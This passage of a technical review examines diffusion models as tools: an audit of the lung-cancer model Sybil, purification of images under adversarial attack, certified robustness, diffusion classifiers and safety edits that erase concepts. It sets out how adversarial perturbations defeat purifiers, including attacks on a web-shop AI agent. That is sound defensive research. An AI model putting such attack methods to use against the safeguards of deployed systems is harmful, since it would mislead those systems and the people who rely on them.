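R is 1 inside the hole and 0 elsewhere. As t runs from 0 to 1, the weight αₜ falls from 1 to 0. In the variant that the audit uses, the noise variance βₜ is zero at both ends and positive in between, so the hole is blank at t = 1. On face photographs with missing regions, this variant reached an FID of 4.63, compared with 5.56 for the most similar earlier bridge and 4.68 for the best one. It also leaves everything outside the hole exactly as it was, which matters more for an audit than the tiny gain in realism over the best earlier bridge.

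In region-constrained counterfactuals, the classifier's gradient steers the filling towards a different prediction. In this audit, Sybil has no influence on the filling, so the bridge doesn't search for a pattern that fools Sybil. This removes the main source of adversarial edits, although the filling may still contain traces that happen to affect the score.

The bridge had worked only on 2D images, so the researchers rebuilt it with 3D convolutions and trained it on small cubes cut from NLST scans. They hid up to 40% of each cube behind random blobs and trained the network to restore what was missing, which required no nodule labels. Nodules rarely take up more than 0.1% of the lung's volume, so the hidden tissue was nearly always healthy, and the bridge learned to fill the gaps with healthy tissue. It therefore removes a nodule when the hidden region covers one.

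The researchers compared the bridge with MAISIv2, an existing CT generator that they adapted to fill holes. The bridge's average error was 66 Hounsfield units (the scale of CT density, on which water is 0 and air about −1,000), compared with 147 for MAISIv2. However, MAISIv2 scored better on structural similarity, with 0.68 against 0.60.

### Pasting a nodule into another patient

Because the bridge generates healthy tissue, it almost never produces a nodule by itself. To insert one, the researchers copy a nodule from another patient's scan and paste it into the new location, where it doesn't match its surroundings. They then add noise to the region up to a level τ and use the bridge to remove the noise.

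This works because noise makes different kinds of images harder to tell apart. Let p be the distribution of real scans and q the distribution of scans with a crudely pasted nodule. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D measures how different they are and is zero if they are identical. For two distributions that go through the same noising process, a theorem by Verdú from 2009 gives

D(pₜ, qₜ) = D(p₀, q₀) − ½ ∫₀ᵗ J(s) ds

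where J is never negative, so the divergence can only fall. Take two bell curves with a variance of 1 and centres 2 apart, for example. Their divergence is 2²/(2 · 1) = 2. Adding noise with a variance of 3 to both gives each a variance of 4, and the divergence drops to 2²/(2 · 4) = 0.5. Once the pasted scan looks like an ordinary noised scan, the bridge can finish it like any other and smooth over the mismatch.

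Sobieski and colleagues overstate the theorem when they write that it guarantees this at the chosen τ. The theorem shows that the divergence falls, but not that it is small enough at any particular noise level before the end. Too little noise leaves the edges of the paste visible, and too much changes or erases the nodule. If the bridge added noise at a constant rate, αₜ would be 1 − t, so the nodule would keep 70% of its weight at τ = 0.3 and only 10% at τ = 0.9.

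The researchers therefore chose τ by experiment. Two radiologists looked at 110 pairs of original and inserted nodules, covering 11 values of τ from 0 to 1. They checked whether the nodule's structure or signs of malignancy had changed, and whether it fitted its new background. The best balance was at τ = 0.3, which the researchers used for all later insertions. But with only about ten pairs per value, the true failure rate at τ = 0.3 could be as high as 31% even if all ten pairs were flawless, and 0.2 or 0.4 might work just as well.

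### Dividing a risk score among nodules

The researchers call their removal method SHNAP, short for Shapley Nodule Attribution Profiles. The bridge removes each nodule once. By combining the filled regions with the original ones, the researchers get a scan for every possible subset of the nodules, and they run Sybil on all of them. A patient with five nodules needs five fillings and 2⁵ = 32 runs. They then approximate the results as

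score ≈ μ + sum over i of φᵢnᵢ + sum over pairs i, j of φᵢⱼnᵢnⱼ

where nᵢ is 1 if nodule i is present and 0 if it is not. The baseline μ is the score without any nodules, φᵢ is the effect of nodule i, and φᵢⱼ is the extra effect of having i and j together. The coefficients are n-Shapley values, from *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (2022). They extend ordinary Shapley values, which give each feature a single number, to interactions among up to n features. The audit uses n = 2.

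Suppose a patient has two nodules. Sybil's score s is in log-odds, so it corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ).

| Nodules left in the scan | Score | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2 | 0.12 |
| First only | −1 | 0.27 |
| Second only | −1.5 | 0.18 |
| Both | 0 | 0.50 |

The first nodule raises the score by 1.0 and the second raises it by 0.5. If these effects added up, the score with both would be −0.5. The actual score is 0, so the interaction is 0.5. Ordinary Shapley values would split the interaction equally, giving 1.25 and 0.75, which hides that each nodule counts for more when the other is there.

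To measure how much of the risk comes from nodules, the researchers define the relative nodule contribution as the risk with all nodules minus the risk with none, divided by the risk with all. In the example, this is (0.50 − 0.12)/0.50, or about 76%. The figure also depends on the baseline. If the baseline were −1 and the nodules added the same 2 points, the risk would rise from 0.27 to 0.73 and their contribution would be 63%. A lower percentage therefore doesn't always mean the nodules had a smaller effect on the score.

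### How good are the edits?

For the removals, the two radiologists tried to distinguish 20 real cubes of lung tissue from 20 with a nodule removed. Their accuracy was 0.57, statistically indistinguishable from guessing, and they tended to answer "real". This is encouraging, but the test is small. If both judged every cube, they gave 80 answers, and the 95% confidence interval is about 0.46 to 0.69, so they may have been able to recognise the synthetic tissue somewhat better than chance.

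Sybil could also react to traces of the redrawing that a radiologist can't see. To check, the researchers used the bridge to redraw random regions of the lungs. The effects were close to zero, which is good evidence that Sybil doesn't respond to redrawing as such. However, these regions excluded the nodules and the areas with high attention. Sybil gives the remaining regions little weight, so a trace there might have no effect even if the same trace would have one in a high-attention area. Redrawing healthy regions that get as much attention as the nodules would be a stricter control.

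The bridge draws a slightly different filling each time, so the researchers repeated the procedure five times. The attributions hardly changed. They also tried four crude fillings, such as the average brightness of the scan, and the attributions varied by orders of magnitude more. This comparison isn't quite fair, because it sets five runs of one method against four different methods. Attributions might also differ between two good generators.

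The approximation seems to fit almost perfectly. The researchers measured the fit with R², which is 1 when the formula reproduces Sybil's score for every subset of nodules. For most patients, R² was about 1 without any interactions, and including pairwise interactions brought it to about 1 for nearly all the others. The researchers take this as strong support for the hypothesis that Sybil combines nodules almost additively.

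Much of this agreement is automatic, though. A patient with one nodule has two scans, and the formula has two coefficients to fit them. A patient with two nodules has four scans and, once the interaction is included, four coefficients. In both cases R² is 1 whatever Sybil does. LUNA25, one of the two datasets in this test, contains 6,163 nodules in 4,069 scans, or about 1.5 per scan, so the fit is automatic for a large share of its patients. Only patients with three or more nodules can test the version with interactions, and with three there are still seven coefficients for eight scans. A separate result for patients with at least four nodules would be far more informative.

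The remaining poor fits came mostly from patients with rare, unusually large nodules, which the bridge doesn't reconstruct well. The researchers expect that training on larger cubes would solve this. For now, the audit is least reliable for some of the nodules that are easiest to see.

### Right and wrong reasons

LUNA25 is a subset of the NLST, the dataset used to train both Sybil and the bridge. Its malignant nodules were confirmed by biopsy, and its benign ones by two years without growth. The other dataset, iLDCT, is an internal collection of 243 scans with more severe cases. Two radiologists outlined its nodules precisely.

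A careful radiologist might also make some of Sybil's mistakes. In one patient without cancer, nodules accounted for 60% of a high predicted risk, and nearly all of that came from a large, dense nodule in the upper right lung. In another, nodules accounted for 78%, mainly because of one with a dense centre and a hazy rim, which can be a sign of invasive cancer but also of pneumonia. But in the second patient's later scans, a different nodule contributed most, which is hard to justify medically.

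Measuring accuracy can also miss problems with how Sybil reaches a correct prediction. In one patient with cancer, Sybil predicted a high risk, but each nodule by itself lowered the score. The interaction between the nodules cancelled this out, so their total contribution was about zero and the high risk came from the rest of the scan.

The pattern seems to extend beyond one patient. Among the LUNA25 patients with cancer, the distribution of relative nodule contribution had two peaks, one of them close to zero. Sobieski and colleagues conclude that Sybil frequently ignores known tumours in favour of the background. Some of the low values may also be due to how the nodules were removed. LUNA25 gives only the coordinates of each nodule, so the researchers removed a sphere around that point. Any part of an irregular tumour outside the sphere stayed in the "nodule-free" scan and could keep the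 score high. Nodules contributed more in iLDCT, where the outlines were precise. The researchers attribute this to the severity of the cases, but the better outlines could also explain some of the difference.

Relying on the background is sometimes justified. Emphysema, for example, is a real risk factor visible outside the nodules. In a preliminary analysis, the baseline score also rose with the patient's age (p = 0.05 on LUNA25 and 0.027 on iLDCT), perhaps because Sybil picks up on bone density. Age predicts cancer, so this can make the scores more accurate, but a doctor who already knows the patient's age gains little from a scan score that partly reflects it.

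### Electrodes, snaps and a chin

SHNAP can only test nodules that someone has already marked. To look for other influences, the researchers applied the same procedure to arbitrary regions, choosing those where Sybil's attention was high. Unlike the nodule tests, this requires access to Sybil's internals. High attention only suggests which regions to test, and the change in Sybil's score after the bridge redraws a region measures that region's influence.

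Several of these regions contained no nodule, and some were outside the patient. In one benign case, half of the predicted risk came from the joint influence of two ECG electrodes on the chest. In another scan, the most influential region contained what looked like the metal snaps of a hospital gown, while the patient's chin lowered the score. Other such regions included an enlarged thyroid and a metal object behind the patient's back.

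The electrodes are the clearest sign of a shortcut. The researchers suggest that Sybil has learned to associate them with seriously ill patients, much as other medical classifiers have learned to recognise a hospital's tag. They didn't test this explanation, which would require checking how often electrodes and cancer occur together in the training data. The examples show that the problem exists, but the researchers don't report how often such objects change a prediction.

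The validation covers these edits less well than the nodule removals, because the radiologists judged lung tissue and the random control regions were also inside the lungs. Redrawing empty space next to the skin in scans without electrodes would show how much of the effect comes from the electrodes themselves. This check would be easy to run, although an effect as large as half the risk is unlikely to be only an artifact of the bridge.

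### The same nodule in thousands of places

Removing nodules can't separate the effect of a nodule from the effect of its location, because each nodule occurs in only one place. The researchers' insertion method, Substitutive Nodule Attribution Probing (SNAP), separates the two by inserting the same nodule at many points and recording the change in Sybil's score each time. In one patient, more than 5,000 insertions of a malignant nodule produced a detailed map of how Sybil's response varied with location. Sybil responded strongly at the base of the lung, more weakly near the pleura (the membrane around the lungs), and not at all at one other point.

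A larger experiment inserted 20 nodules, half of them malignant, into scans from 12 patients, at about 900 positions for each nodule-scan pair. Across the roughly 200,000 insertions, nodules in the upper lobes raised Sybil's score more than those in the middle and lower lobes (p ≤ 0.009). This fits established clinical risk models, in which a nodule in an upper lobe is more likely to be cancer. There was no difference between the left and right lungs, which is also as expected. Sybil therefore seems to have learned a medically sensible preference, although 12 patients is a small sample for a general claim about its behaviour.

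The response near the pleura is more worrying, because the most common type of lung cancer usually arises in the outer part of the lung. Inserted nodules raised the score less the closer they were to the pleura (p < 0.001). But with so many insertions, even a small effect would give a tiny p-value, and distance alone explained only 7% of the variation. Letting the trend differ between nodules raised this to 46%. In that analysis, only the malignant nodules had less effect near the pleura. Part of the increase from 7% to 46% is probably because some nodules raise the score more than others wherever they are.

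The insertion method could also be less reliable at the pleura, where the bridge has to blend a nodule into the dense chest wall. Evidence from two patients with real tumours makes this less likely to be the whole explanation, because it comes from removing nodules rather than inserting them. In one patient, both nodules lay next to the pleura and together accounted for only 11% of a risk that Sybil badly underestimated. In the other, a malignant nodule at the pleura had almost no influence in scans from successive years.

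The researchers propose that zero-padding causes Sybil's weakness near the pleura. Convolutional networks usually fill in the values beyond the edge of their input with zeros. *Mind the Pad* (2020) showed that this can distort features near the edges and make small objects harder to detect. But the chest wall and some empty space lie between the pleura and the edge of the scan, so padding would have to act mainly through the deeper layers, where one cell of the grid covers a large part of the chest. The researchers didn't test this. One could shift a scan within its frame and see whether the weak zone moves with the lung or stays near the frame's edge. If it moved with the lung, the cause would more likely be something Sybil learned, for example that nodules at the pleura were usually harmless in its training data.

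### Did understanding diffusion models help?

The audit strongly supports using a diffusion model as a tool, but removing a nodule requires only a generator that can fill the gap convincingly and leave the rest of the scan unchanged. The formula that protects the rest of the scan is a choice about how to add noise and doesn't rely on any discovery about a trained network.

Insertion comes closer to the DeMeTeR hypothesis because it relies on a property of the noised latent. A moderately noised scan keeps the form of a nodule but loses the mismatch at its edges. However, Verdú's theorem predates diffusion models and applies to any distribution, and the researchers chose τ based on the radiologists' judgements rather than an analysis of the representation.

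The four selected papers on Sobieski's homepage show how the approach has changed. Global Counterfactual Directions (2024) depends on the semantic code, while the later three, including this audit, depend on controlling which part of an image may change. This control makes the explanations easier to trust but less relevant to the claim that understanding diffusion representations helps with other networks.

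SHNAP and SNAP add or remove whole nodules, so they don't show whether Sybil responds to a nodule's size, density or spiky outline. Knowledge of the representation could still help separate these properties. If researchers found a direction in the bridge's activations that made a nodule spikier without enlarging it, they could test whether Sybil responds to the outline alone.

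## Using a diffusion model to make image classification robust

The Sybil audit used a diffusion model to find faults in another network. Diffusion models can also protect a network against adversarial perturbations, faint patterns that can change its prediction. The usual defence is adversarial training, which trains the classifier on perturbed images. This requires retraining and works best against the kind of perturbation used in training. A diffusion model can instead clean each image before it reaches an existing classifier, or do the classifying itself.

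### Noise, denoise, classify

*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure, a method that cleans images before they are classified. It adds noise to the incoming image up to some step t*, runs the reverse process to recover a clean image, and passes the result to the classifier. Neither the diffusion model nor the classifier needs retraining. The noise should drown out the adversarial perturbation, and the denoiser should not restore it because it learned from ordinary images.

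As with the inserted nodules in the Sybil audit, the amount of noise is a compromise. More of the attacker's perturbation remains if there is less noise, but adding more means the denoiser has to fill in missing details and may change what the picture shows. In the main test on CIFAR-10, t* was a tenth of the way through the forward process, where the image has a weight of 0.95 and the noise a weight of 0.32. The attacker could change each colour value by up to 8/255, or about 0.06 on the diffusion model's scale from −1 to 1, so the noise was typically about five times as large as the perturbation. As t* increased, accuracy on clean images fell steadily, while accuracy on attacked images (robust accuracy) rose and then fell.

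DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 70.6%, compared with 65.2% for the best adversarially trained classifier of the same architecture trained without extra data. On ImageNet, with a smaller perturbation and a standard ResNet-50 classifier, it scored 40.9%, compared with 37.9%. Its advantage was greater on attacks that the adversarially trained classifiers had not been trained on. One such classifier scored 49.0% on the kind of perturbation it had trained on but only 4.8% on slight spatial distortions, while DiffPure scored 70.0% and 55.0% on the same two attacks.

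When Nie and colleagues replaced the random sampler with a deterministic one, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 70.6% to 39.9%, although accuracy on clean images rose slightly. This hinted at a problem, because much of the protection seemed to come from the randomness rather than the cleaning.

### Stricter tests

A defence looks stronger than it is when the attack used to test it is weak. A strong attack on a purifier requires calculating how a small change to the input affects the classifier's output after dozens of denoising steps, which takes a lot of memory. Nie and colleagues used an approximation that saves memory. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, instead calculated the effect directly on a shortened version of the denoising process. With the same type of attack, DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 74.4% under the approximation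 and 46.8% under the direct calculation. The best adversarially trained classifier of the same architecture scored 66.0%. On ImageNet, DiffPure scored 38.7%, about the same as adversarial training at 39.1%. *ADBM* (2024) later reported a similar 45.8% for DiffPure on CIFAR-10.

Nie and colleagues had found that purification helped classifiers that already had adversarial training. But when Lee and Kim tested one such classifier under the stricter attack, purification lowered its robust accuracy from 69.0% to 58.2%. Lee and Kim's own version of purification, however, which cleans the image eight times with gradually increasing noise, reached 55.8% on CIFAR-10 and 42.2% on ImageNet, where it beat adversarial training.

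Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, measured how much of the protection comes from randomness. They used the same random numbers to compute the attack and to test the defence, so the attack targeted the exact purifier it would face. Robust accuracy fell from 71.9% to 23.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 63.7% to 29.5% on ImageNet. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) had reached a similar conclusion with the same kind of test.

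A real attacker can't know which random numbers the defender will draw, so 23.7% underestimates how well the defence would work in practice. It is better read as a measure of what the cleaning contributes by itself. But randomness is unreliable protection, because an attacker can find a better perturbation by averaging over more draws, and one who can submit the same image many times can keep trying until the defence fails.

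### Cleaned images are not the originals

Liu and Wei found that purification, despite its name, usually moves an attacked image further from the clean original. On CIFAR-10, the average distance from the original was 1.08 before purification and 3.64 after. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) likewise found that purification often weakens a perturbation but rarely restores the original response. The classifier can still label the image correctly because the denoiser's changes, though larger than the attacker's, are not designed to mislead it.

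Liu and Wei attribute the protection that remains without randomness to compression. When they fixed the random numbers and purified many slightly different versions of an image, the radius of the set shrank from 1.00 to 0.24. An attacker therefore has to change the input more to change the classifier's input by the same amount. More noise gave more compression and more protection. With noise up to step 10, distances shrank to 55% of their original size and robust accuracy was 0.1%. At step 100 the figures were 23% and 23.7%, and at step 150 they were 20% and 35.3%.

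This finding about diffusion models matters for the safety of other networks, so it is closer to the DeMeTeR hypothesis than DiffPure is. However, it describes how the denoiser's output depends on its input, not what its activations represent. Liu and Wei hope it will guide better defences but do not propose one.

### Purification in 2026

Researchers now test purifiers more strictly, though this takes a lot of computation. *Keep It Real* (2025) needed two high-end graphics cards for two days to carry out one successful attack on a diffusion purifier. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) notes that the standard suite of attacks tends to overestimate how robust these defences are, and uses a version that calculates the effect of the whole denoising process.

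Newer attacks also make smoother changes, which are harder for a denoiser to remove because they are closer to natural image content. *TARO* (2026) reports that two standard purifiers had a robust accuracy of 0.0% on CIFAR-10 under one such attack, while the paper's own purifier did better. The attack doesn't follow the usual limit on the change to each pixel, so this result isn't directly comparable with Lee and Kim's 46.8%. It does show that a purifier's score against one kind of perturbation is a poor guide to its score against another.

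Purification looks more useful against attackers who don't know about it. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested it on an AI agent that looks at a web shop and chooses one of five products. The attacker knew which model the agent used but didn't know there was a purifier. They altered the photo of a wrong product so that the agent would pick it. The changes were designed to survive the resizing and compression that websites apply, and they were visible, though people could still recognise the products.

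With a diffusion purifier, the agent chose correctly on 85.0% of 60 attacked pages, while its accuracy on clean pages fell by 3.0 percentage points. Simple treatments that lowered clean accuracy by no more than this, such as mild JPEG compression, reached at most 40.0% on attacked pages. Very heavy compression reached 68.3% but lowered clean accuracy by 7.5 points. The purifier's results are good, but the history of DiffPure gives reason to doubt that it would do as well against attackers who know about the defence.

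Purifying an image at the wrong resolution can do more harm than the attack. Earlier purifiers shrink every image to the size that the diffusion model accepts, often 256 × 256 pixels. When the agent had to answer questions about text in photographs, this lowered accuracy on clean images by 35.7 points. Purifying the photograph in overlapping tiles at full resolution and taking a vote over 20 runs lowered it by only 4.0 points.

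The purifier that Lin and colleagues used adds extra noise to the regions that seem most important, which they located using the agent's internal activations. This targeting added no robustness over a single noise level for the whole image, so information about the target's representation didn't help here. DiffPure uses no such information, and it protected convolutional networks and a transformer without anyone examining what they or the diffusion model represented. Purification is therefore evidence that a diffusion model can be a useful tool for other networks, but not that a finding about one network's representation holds in another.

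### A guarantee for small changes

Tests with attacks can't rule out a better attack. Randomised smoothing can, for perturbations below a certain size. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to an image many times, classify every noisy copy, and answer with the most common label. If that label has a probability of at least p, where p is above one half, no perturbation shorter than

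R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the answer. The length of a perturbation is the square root of the sum of its squared changes to the pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p.

Suppose that σ is 0.5 and the classifier labels 90% of the noisy copies "dog". Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, so the certified radius R is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. A perturbation shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. In the worst case, the boundary between "dog" and everything else is a flat surface at right angles to the shift, and a shift of length d lowers the probability of "dog" to Φ(1.28 − d/0.5). This probability is still 61% at d = 0.5 and reaches 50% at d = 0.64, so "dog" can lose its majority only beyond that distance. The proof holds regardless of how the classifier works.

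Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy images, which makes p low, so Cohen and colleagues had to train theirs on noise. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, avoided this by denoising each copy with an existing diffusion model before classifying it. The guarantee still holds, because a denoiser followed by a classifier is just another classifier. The only adjustment is to find the step t at which the diffusion model expects the right amount of noise:

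√((1 − ᾱₜ) / ᾱₜ) = 2σ

The factor of 2 is needed because the diffusion model's pixel scale is twice as wide. On the schedule of Ho and colleagues, a σ of 0.5 corresponds to roughly step 260, where image and noise have equal weight.

The method denoises in a single pass, using the model's direct estimate of the clean image. Running all the random denoising steps gave sharper images but added false details that could turn the object into something else. A deterministic sampler with several steps did better than either but took more computation.

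On ImageNet, the method classified 71.1% of images correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.5, compared with 57.0% for the best earlier method. At a radius of 3, it did worse than the best earlier method (13.1% compared with 23.4%). Some of the improvement came from a better classifier. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5, a large classifier pretrained on other images reached 63.0%, but a smaller one trained only on CIFAR-10 reached 55.7%, below the best earlier result without extra data (60.4%). Fine-tuning the smaller classifier on denoised images raised its result to 63.8%.

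Training diffusion models on many noise levels also helped, evidently because it makes a network better at removing noise at a single level. Carlini and colleagues trained one denoiser only on noise with a σ of 0.5 and another on the full range of noise levels, then tested both at 0.5. A classifier was right on 60.1% of the images from the specialised denoiser and 72.3% of those from the general one.

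The certified changes are very small. Spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image, a perturbation of length 0.64 changes each value by less than half of one of the 256 brightness levels. The ImageNet attacks on DiffPure could change every value by four levels, a length of about 6.1, so these certificates don't cover them. Certification is also slow. For CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each image, which takes about two minutes per image at the speed they report.

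*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) still describes smoothing as certifying only against small attacks and lowering accuracy on ordinary images. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) addresses a related weakness, which is that denoised images differ from the clean ones the classifier was trained on.

### Classifying by denoising error

A diffusion model that accepts a label or caption can also replace the classifier. If the picture shows a beagle, the model should estimate the noise slightly better with the caption "a photo of a beagle" than with "a photo of a cat". Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, turned this into a decision rule. For an image x and candidate labels c, choose

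the c with the lowest average over t and ε of ‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t, c)‖²

where ε̂ is the model's estimate of the added noise ε. The average error is an approximate measure of how improbable the image is under the label. If all labels are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' theorem then favours the label with the lowest error.

In this invented example, a photograph of a spaniel gets three random draws of noise and three candidate labels:

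| Draw | Spaniel | Beagle | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.210 | 0.214 | 0.222 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.108 | 0.121 |
| 3 | 0.342 | 0.341 | 0.350 |
| Average | 0.219 | 0.221 | 0.231 |

"Spaniel" wins overall, although "beagle" did slightly better on the third draw. The errors differ far more between draws than between labels, so every label must be tested on the same noise. If "spaniel" were tested only on draw 3 and "beagle" only on draw 2, "beagle" would win easily just because errors are lower on draw 2.

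The example takes nine runs of the network, one for each combination of label and draw. With 1,000 ImageNet categories and 250 draws, one image would need 250,000 runs. Li and colleagues save time by dropping unlikely labels early. For 37 breeds of pet, they try every breed 25 times, keep the best five, and try each of those another 225 times. This reduces the number of runs from 9,250 to 2,050, which take about 18 seconds per photograph. An ImageNet photograph still takes around 1,000 seconds with Stable Diffusion.

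Without any training on labelled examples, Stable Diffusion 2.0 correctly classified 87.3% of the pet photographs and 61.4% of the ImageNet photographs. A small CLIP model scored 85.4% and 58.2%, and a large OpenCLIP model scored 94.6% and 76.8%. Li and colleagues reached 79.1% on ImageNet with a diffusion transformer trained on that dataset. The best ordinary classifier in their comparison scored 81.2%.

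The most informative noise level for classification differed from the best one for a probe. When only one step was used, accuracy on pets was highest near step 500, whereas Kim and colleagues found the purest pet features at step 25. When there is little noise, the denoiser can probably remove it using the pixels alone, so the label makes hardly any difference.

### Shape, shortcuts and unfamiliar images

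There is a good argument that classifiers built from diffusion models should be less prone to shortcuts. An ordinary classifier can stop learning once it finds a feature that separates the training labels, even if that feature is a copyright tag. A generative model has to account for the rest of the picture too. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) makes this argument and reports leading results on five image and text benchmarks in which the test data differ from the training data.

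Ordinary ImageNet classifiers often rely on texture more than people do. In *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (2023), Jaini, Clark and Geirhos tested Google's diffusion model Imagen on pictures in which shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. When Imagen chose one of the two, it chose the shape 99% of the time. This may be partly because the noise used in diffusion destroys fine texture before coarse shape.

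The 2023 results of Li and colleagues are more mixed. Their diffusion classifier scored 30.2% on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because an ordinary classifier, a ResNet-50, got them wrong. The best ordinary classifier trained on the same data scored 20.8%. But the diffusion classifier had no such advantage on two other sets of unfamiliar photographs, and on one of them, ObjectNet, it scored 33.9% against 39.9%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it may do well on ImageNet-A just because it makes different mistakes.

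The broadest test so far was less favourable to diffusion models than the early results. Li and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion beat OpenCLIP by 38.5% to 33.0% at matching pictures to captions that contain the same words in a different order. *Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply* (Jeong, Uselis and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 33 tasks from ten benchmarks. Stable Diffusion 3 was best at judging the relative positions of objects, but CLIP models were usually better at recognising and counting them. Stable Diffusion 3 averaged 39%, below the 43% of earlier versions, even though it is better at generating complex scenes.

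To find out why, Jeong and colleagues had three versions of Stable Diffusion classify pictures that the models had generated themselves. Each did well on its own pictures and worse on those from the other versions. Stable Diffusion 3 lost the most accuracy, up to 38 points on pictures of two objects. The captions described the same kinds of scene, so much of the loss probably comes from the style of the images, although some models' pictures could also be harder to classify. A classifier that prefers shape to texture can apparently still be affected by changes in style.

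Some of this loss is avoidable. Jeong and colleagues used 5% of a dataset to learn how much weight to give each noise level, and another 5% to check the choice. Stable Diffusion 3 improved from 63% to 98% on a task that requires matching colours and shapes to the right objects, and from 30% to 42% on a task about spatial relations. The older versions of Stable Diffusion gained little. The best weights varied between models and tasks, so they can't simply be carried over to a new model.

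A diffusion classifier replaces the target network instead of protecting it, so its accuracy isn't evidence of whether knowledge about diffusion models transfers to other networks. The results on shape are more relevant, and they are evidence against a shared representation. If a diffusion model recognises a cat mainly by its outline and an ordinary classifier recognises it mainly by its fur, then knowing which features one model uses is little help in predicting which features the other uses.

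## Moving safety edits from one model to another

Researchers already make diffusion models safer by finding the features that respond to unwanted content, such as nudity, and editing the model so that it stops producing that content. This requires collecting activations, training a dictionary, choosing the features and tuning the strength of the edit, so a company that runs five image generators would rather do it once than five times. It can reuse an edit only if the other models represent the content in the same way, or if there is a reliable way to translate between their representations.

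### Erasing a concept with a sparse autoencoder

Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, erase concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.5 without changing its weights:

1. Generate images from 81,600 short prompts and record the output of one cross-attention block at each of 50 denoising steps. Each output is a 16 × 16 grid with 1,280 numbers at every position.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder on these vectors, pooling all positions and steps.
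3. Score each feature for the concept to erase, for example horses. The score is the feature's share of all activation in images of horses, minus its share in other images. A high score marks a feature that is active for horses and little else.
4. While the model generates a new image, pass the block's output through the autoencoder. Wherever a high-scoring feature is more active than usual, replace its value f with γ · μ · f, where μ is its average in images of horses and γ is a negative number.
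5. Decode the result, add back whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, and pass it to the next block.

If f is 4, μ is 2 and γ is −1, the new value is −8. The method therefore pushes the activations in the opposite direction rather than just switching the feature off, and they may reach values that the model never produces by itself. One setting of γ worked for all styles, but Cywiński and Deja had to tune it separately for each object.

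They tested the method on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark with 50 artistic styles and 20 kinds of object. A classifier is used to measure how often the erased concept is gone, how often the classifier still recognises other concepts of the same type, and how often it recognises concepts of the other type (styles, if the method erased an object). The comparison method, SalUn, fine-tunes the weights that matter most for the concept. All figures are percentages, and higher is better.

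| Method | Erases | Concept gone | Same type kept | Other type kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | styles | 96.8 | 98.7 | 98.1 |
| SalUn | styles | 86.3 | 90.4 | 95.1 |
| SAeUron | objects | 84.2 | 90.1 | 76.8 |
| SalUn | objects | 86.9 | 96.4 | 99.6 |

SAeUron did better than all nine other methods at erasing styles. But after it erased an object, the classifier recognised the requested style in only 77% of images, compared with nearly 100% for SalUn. SAeUron also slows generation by about 10%.

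*Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) found a bigger problem, which is that SAeUron's erasures often damage the image. The benchmark doesn't measure image quality, so a grey blob in place of the horse counts as a successful erasure. A vision-language model found visible artefacts in 57% of SAeUron's object erasures, compared with 2% of images from the unedited model. At a typical editing strength, about 28% of the edited activation values lay outside the model's normal range.

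The features did locate the concept well. When Cassano and colleagues used them only to find it, and overwrote the marked positions with activations copied from elsewhere in the same image, the artefact rate fell to 16%. People can sometimes recover erased content, so a successful erasure doesn't prove that the model has lost the concept.

### Variants of the same base model

Safety edits are easiest to transfer between models that started from the same weights. Users often fine-tune Stable Diffusion to produce a particular look and share the result, so there are thousands of closely related models that may all need the same edit.

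Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *One-dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All*, designed an edit for this situation. A layer of the model normally computes Wx from its input x. Their adapter adds one term:

y = Wx + (v · x) · s

The adapter computes v · x, which measures how far the input x points along a learned direction v, and adds that multiple of a second learned direction s. Training adjusts v and s until the model treats a prompt for the erased concept, such as Snoopy, like a prompt for a chosen substitute. A second loss term keeps the output for unrelated concepts unchanged. During generation, another factor strengthens the adapter's effect when the prompt resembles the erased concept and weakens it when it doesn't.

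The adapter changes other concepts less than the alternatives do, but it erases the target less thoroughly. After it erased Snoopy, CLIP classified 20% of the images as the substitute concept, compared with 78% for ESD, which fine-tunes the model. But pictures of Mickey Mouse changed far less with the adapter, with an FID from the originals of 28, compared with 129 for ESD. An adapter for erasing nudity reduced the number of exposed body parts by 85% on I2P, a set of 4,703 risky prompts.

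Lyu and colleagues trained their adapters on Stable Diffusion 1.4, then added them without changes to version 1.5 and three popular community models. The adapters erased the concepts in those models too. This makes sense because fine-tuning starts from existing weights and usually changes them little, so v and s should still correspond to much the same things. Reuse also saves computation. By their figures, erasing 20 concepts from five models takes about 24 GPU-hours of training with adapters and 70 with ESD, which must be retrained for each model.

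However, the evidence for transfer is sample images, which can't show how often the erasure fails. Part of the edit also doesn't need to be transferred, because the factor that scales the adapter depends only on the prompt.

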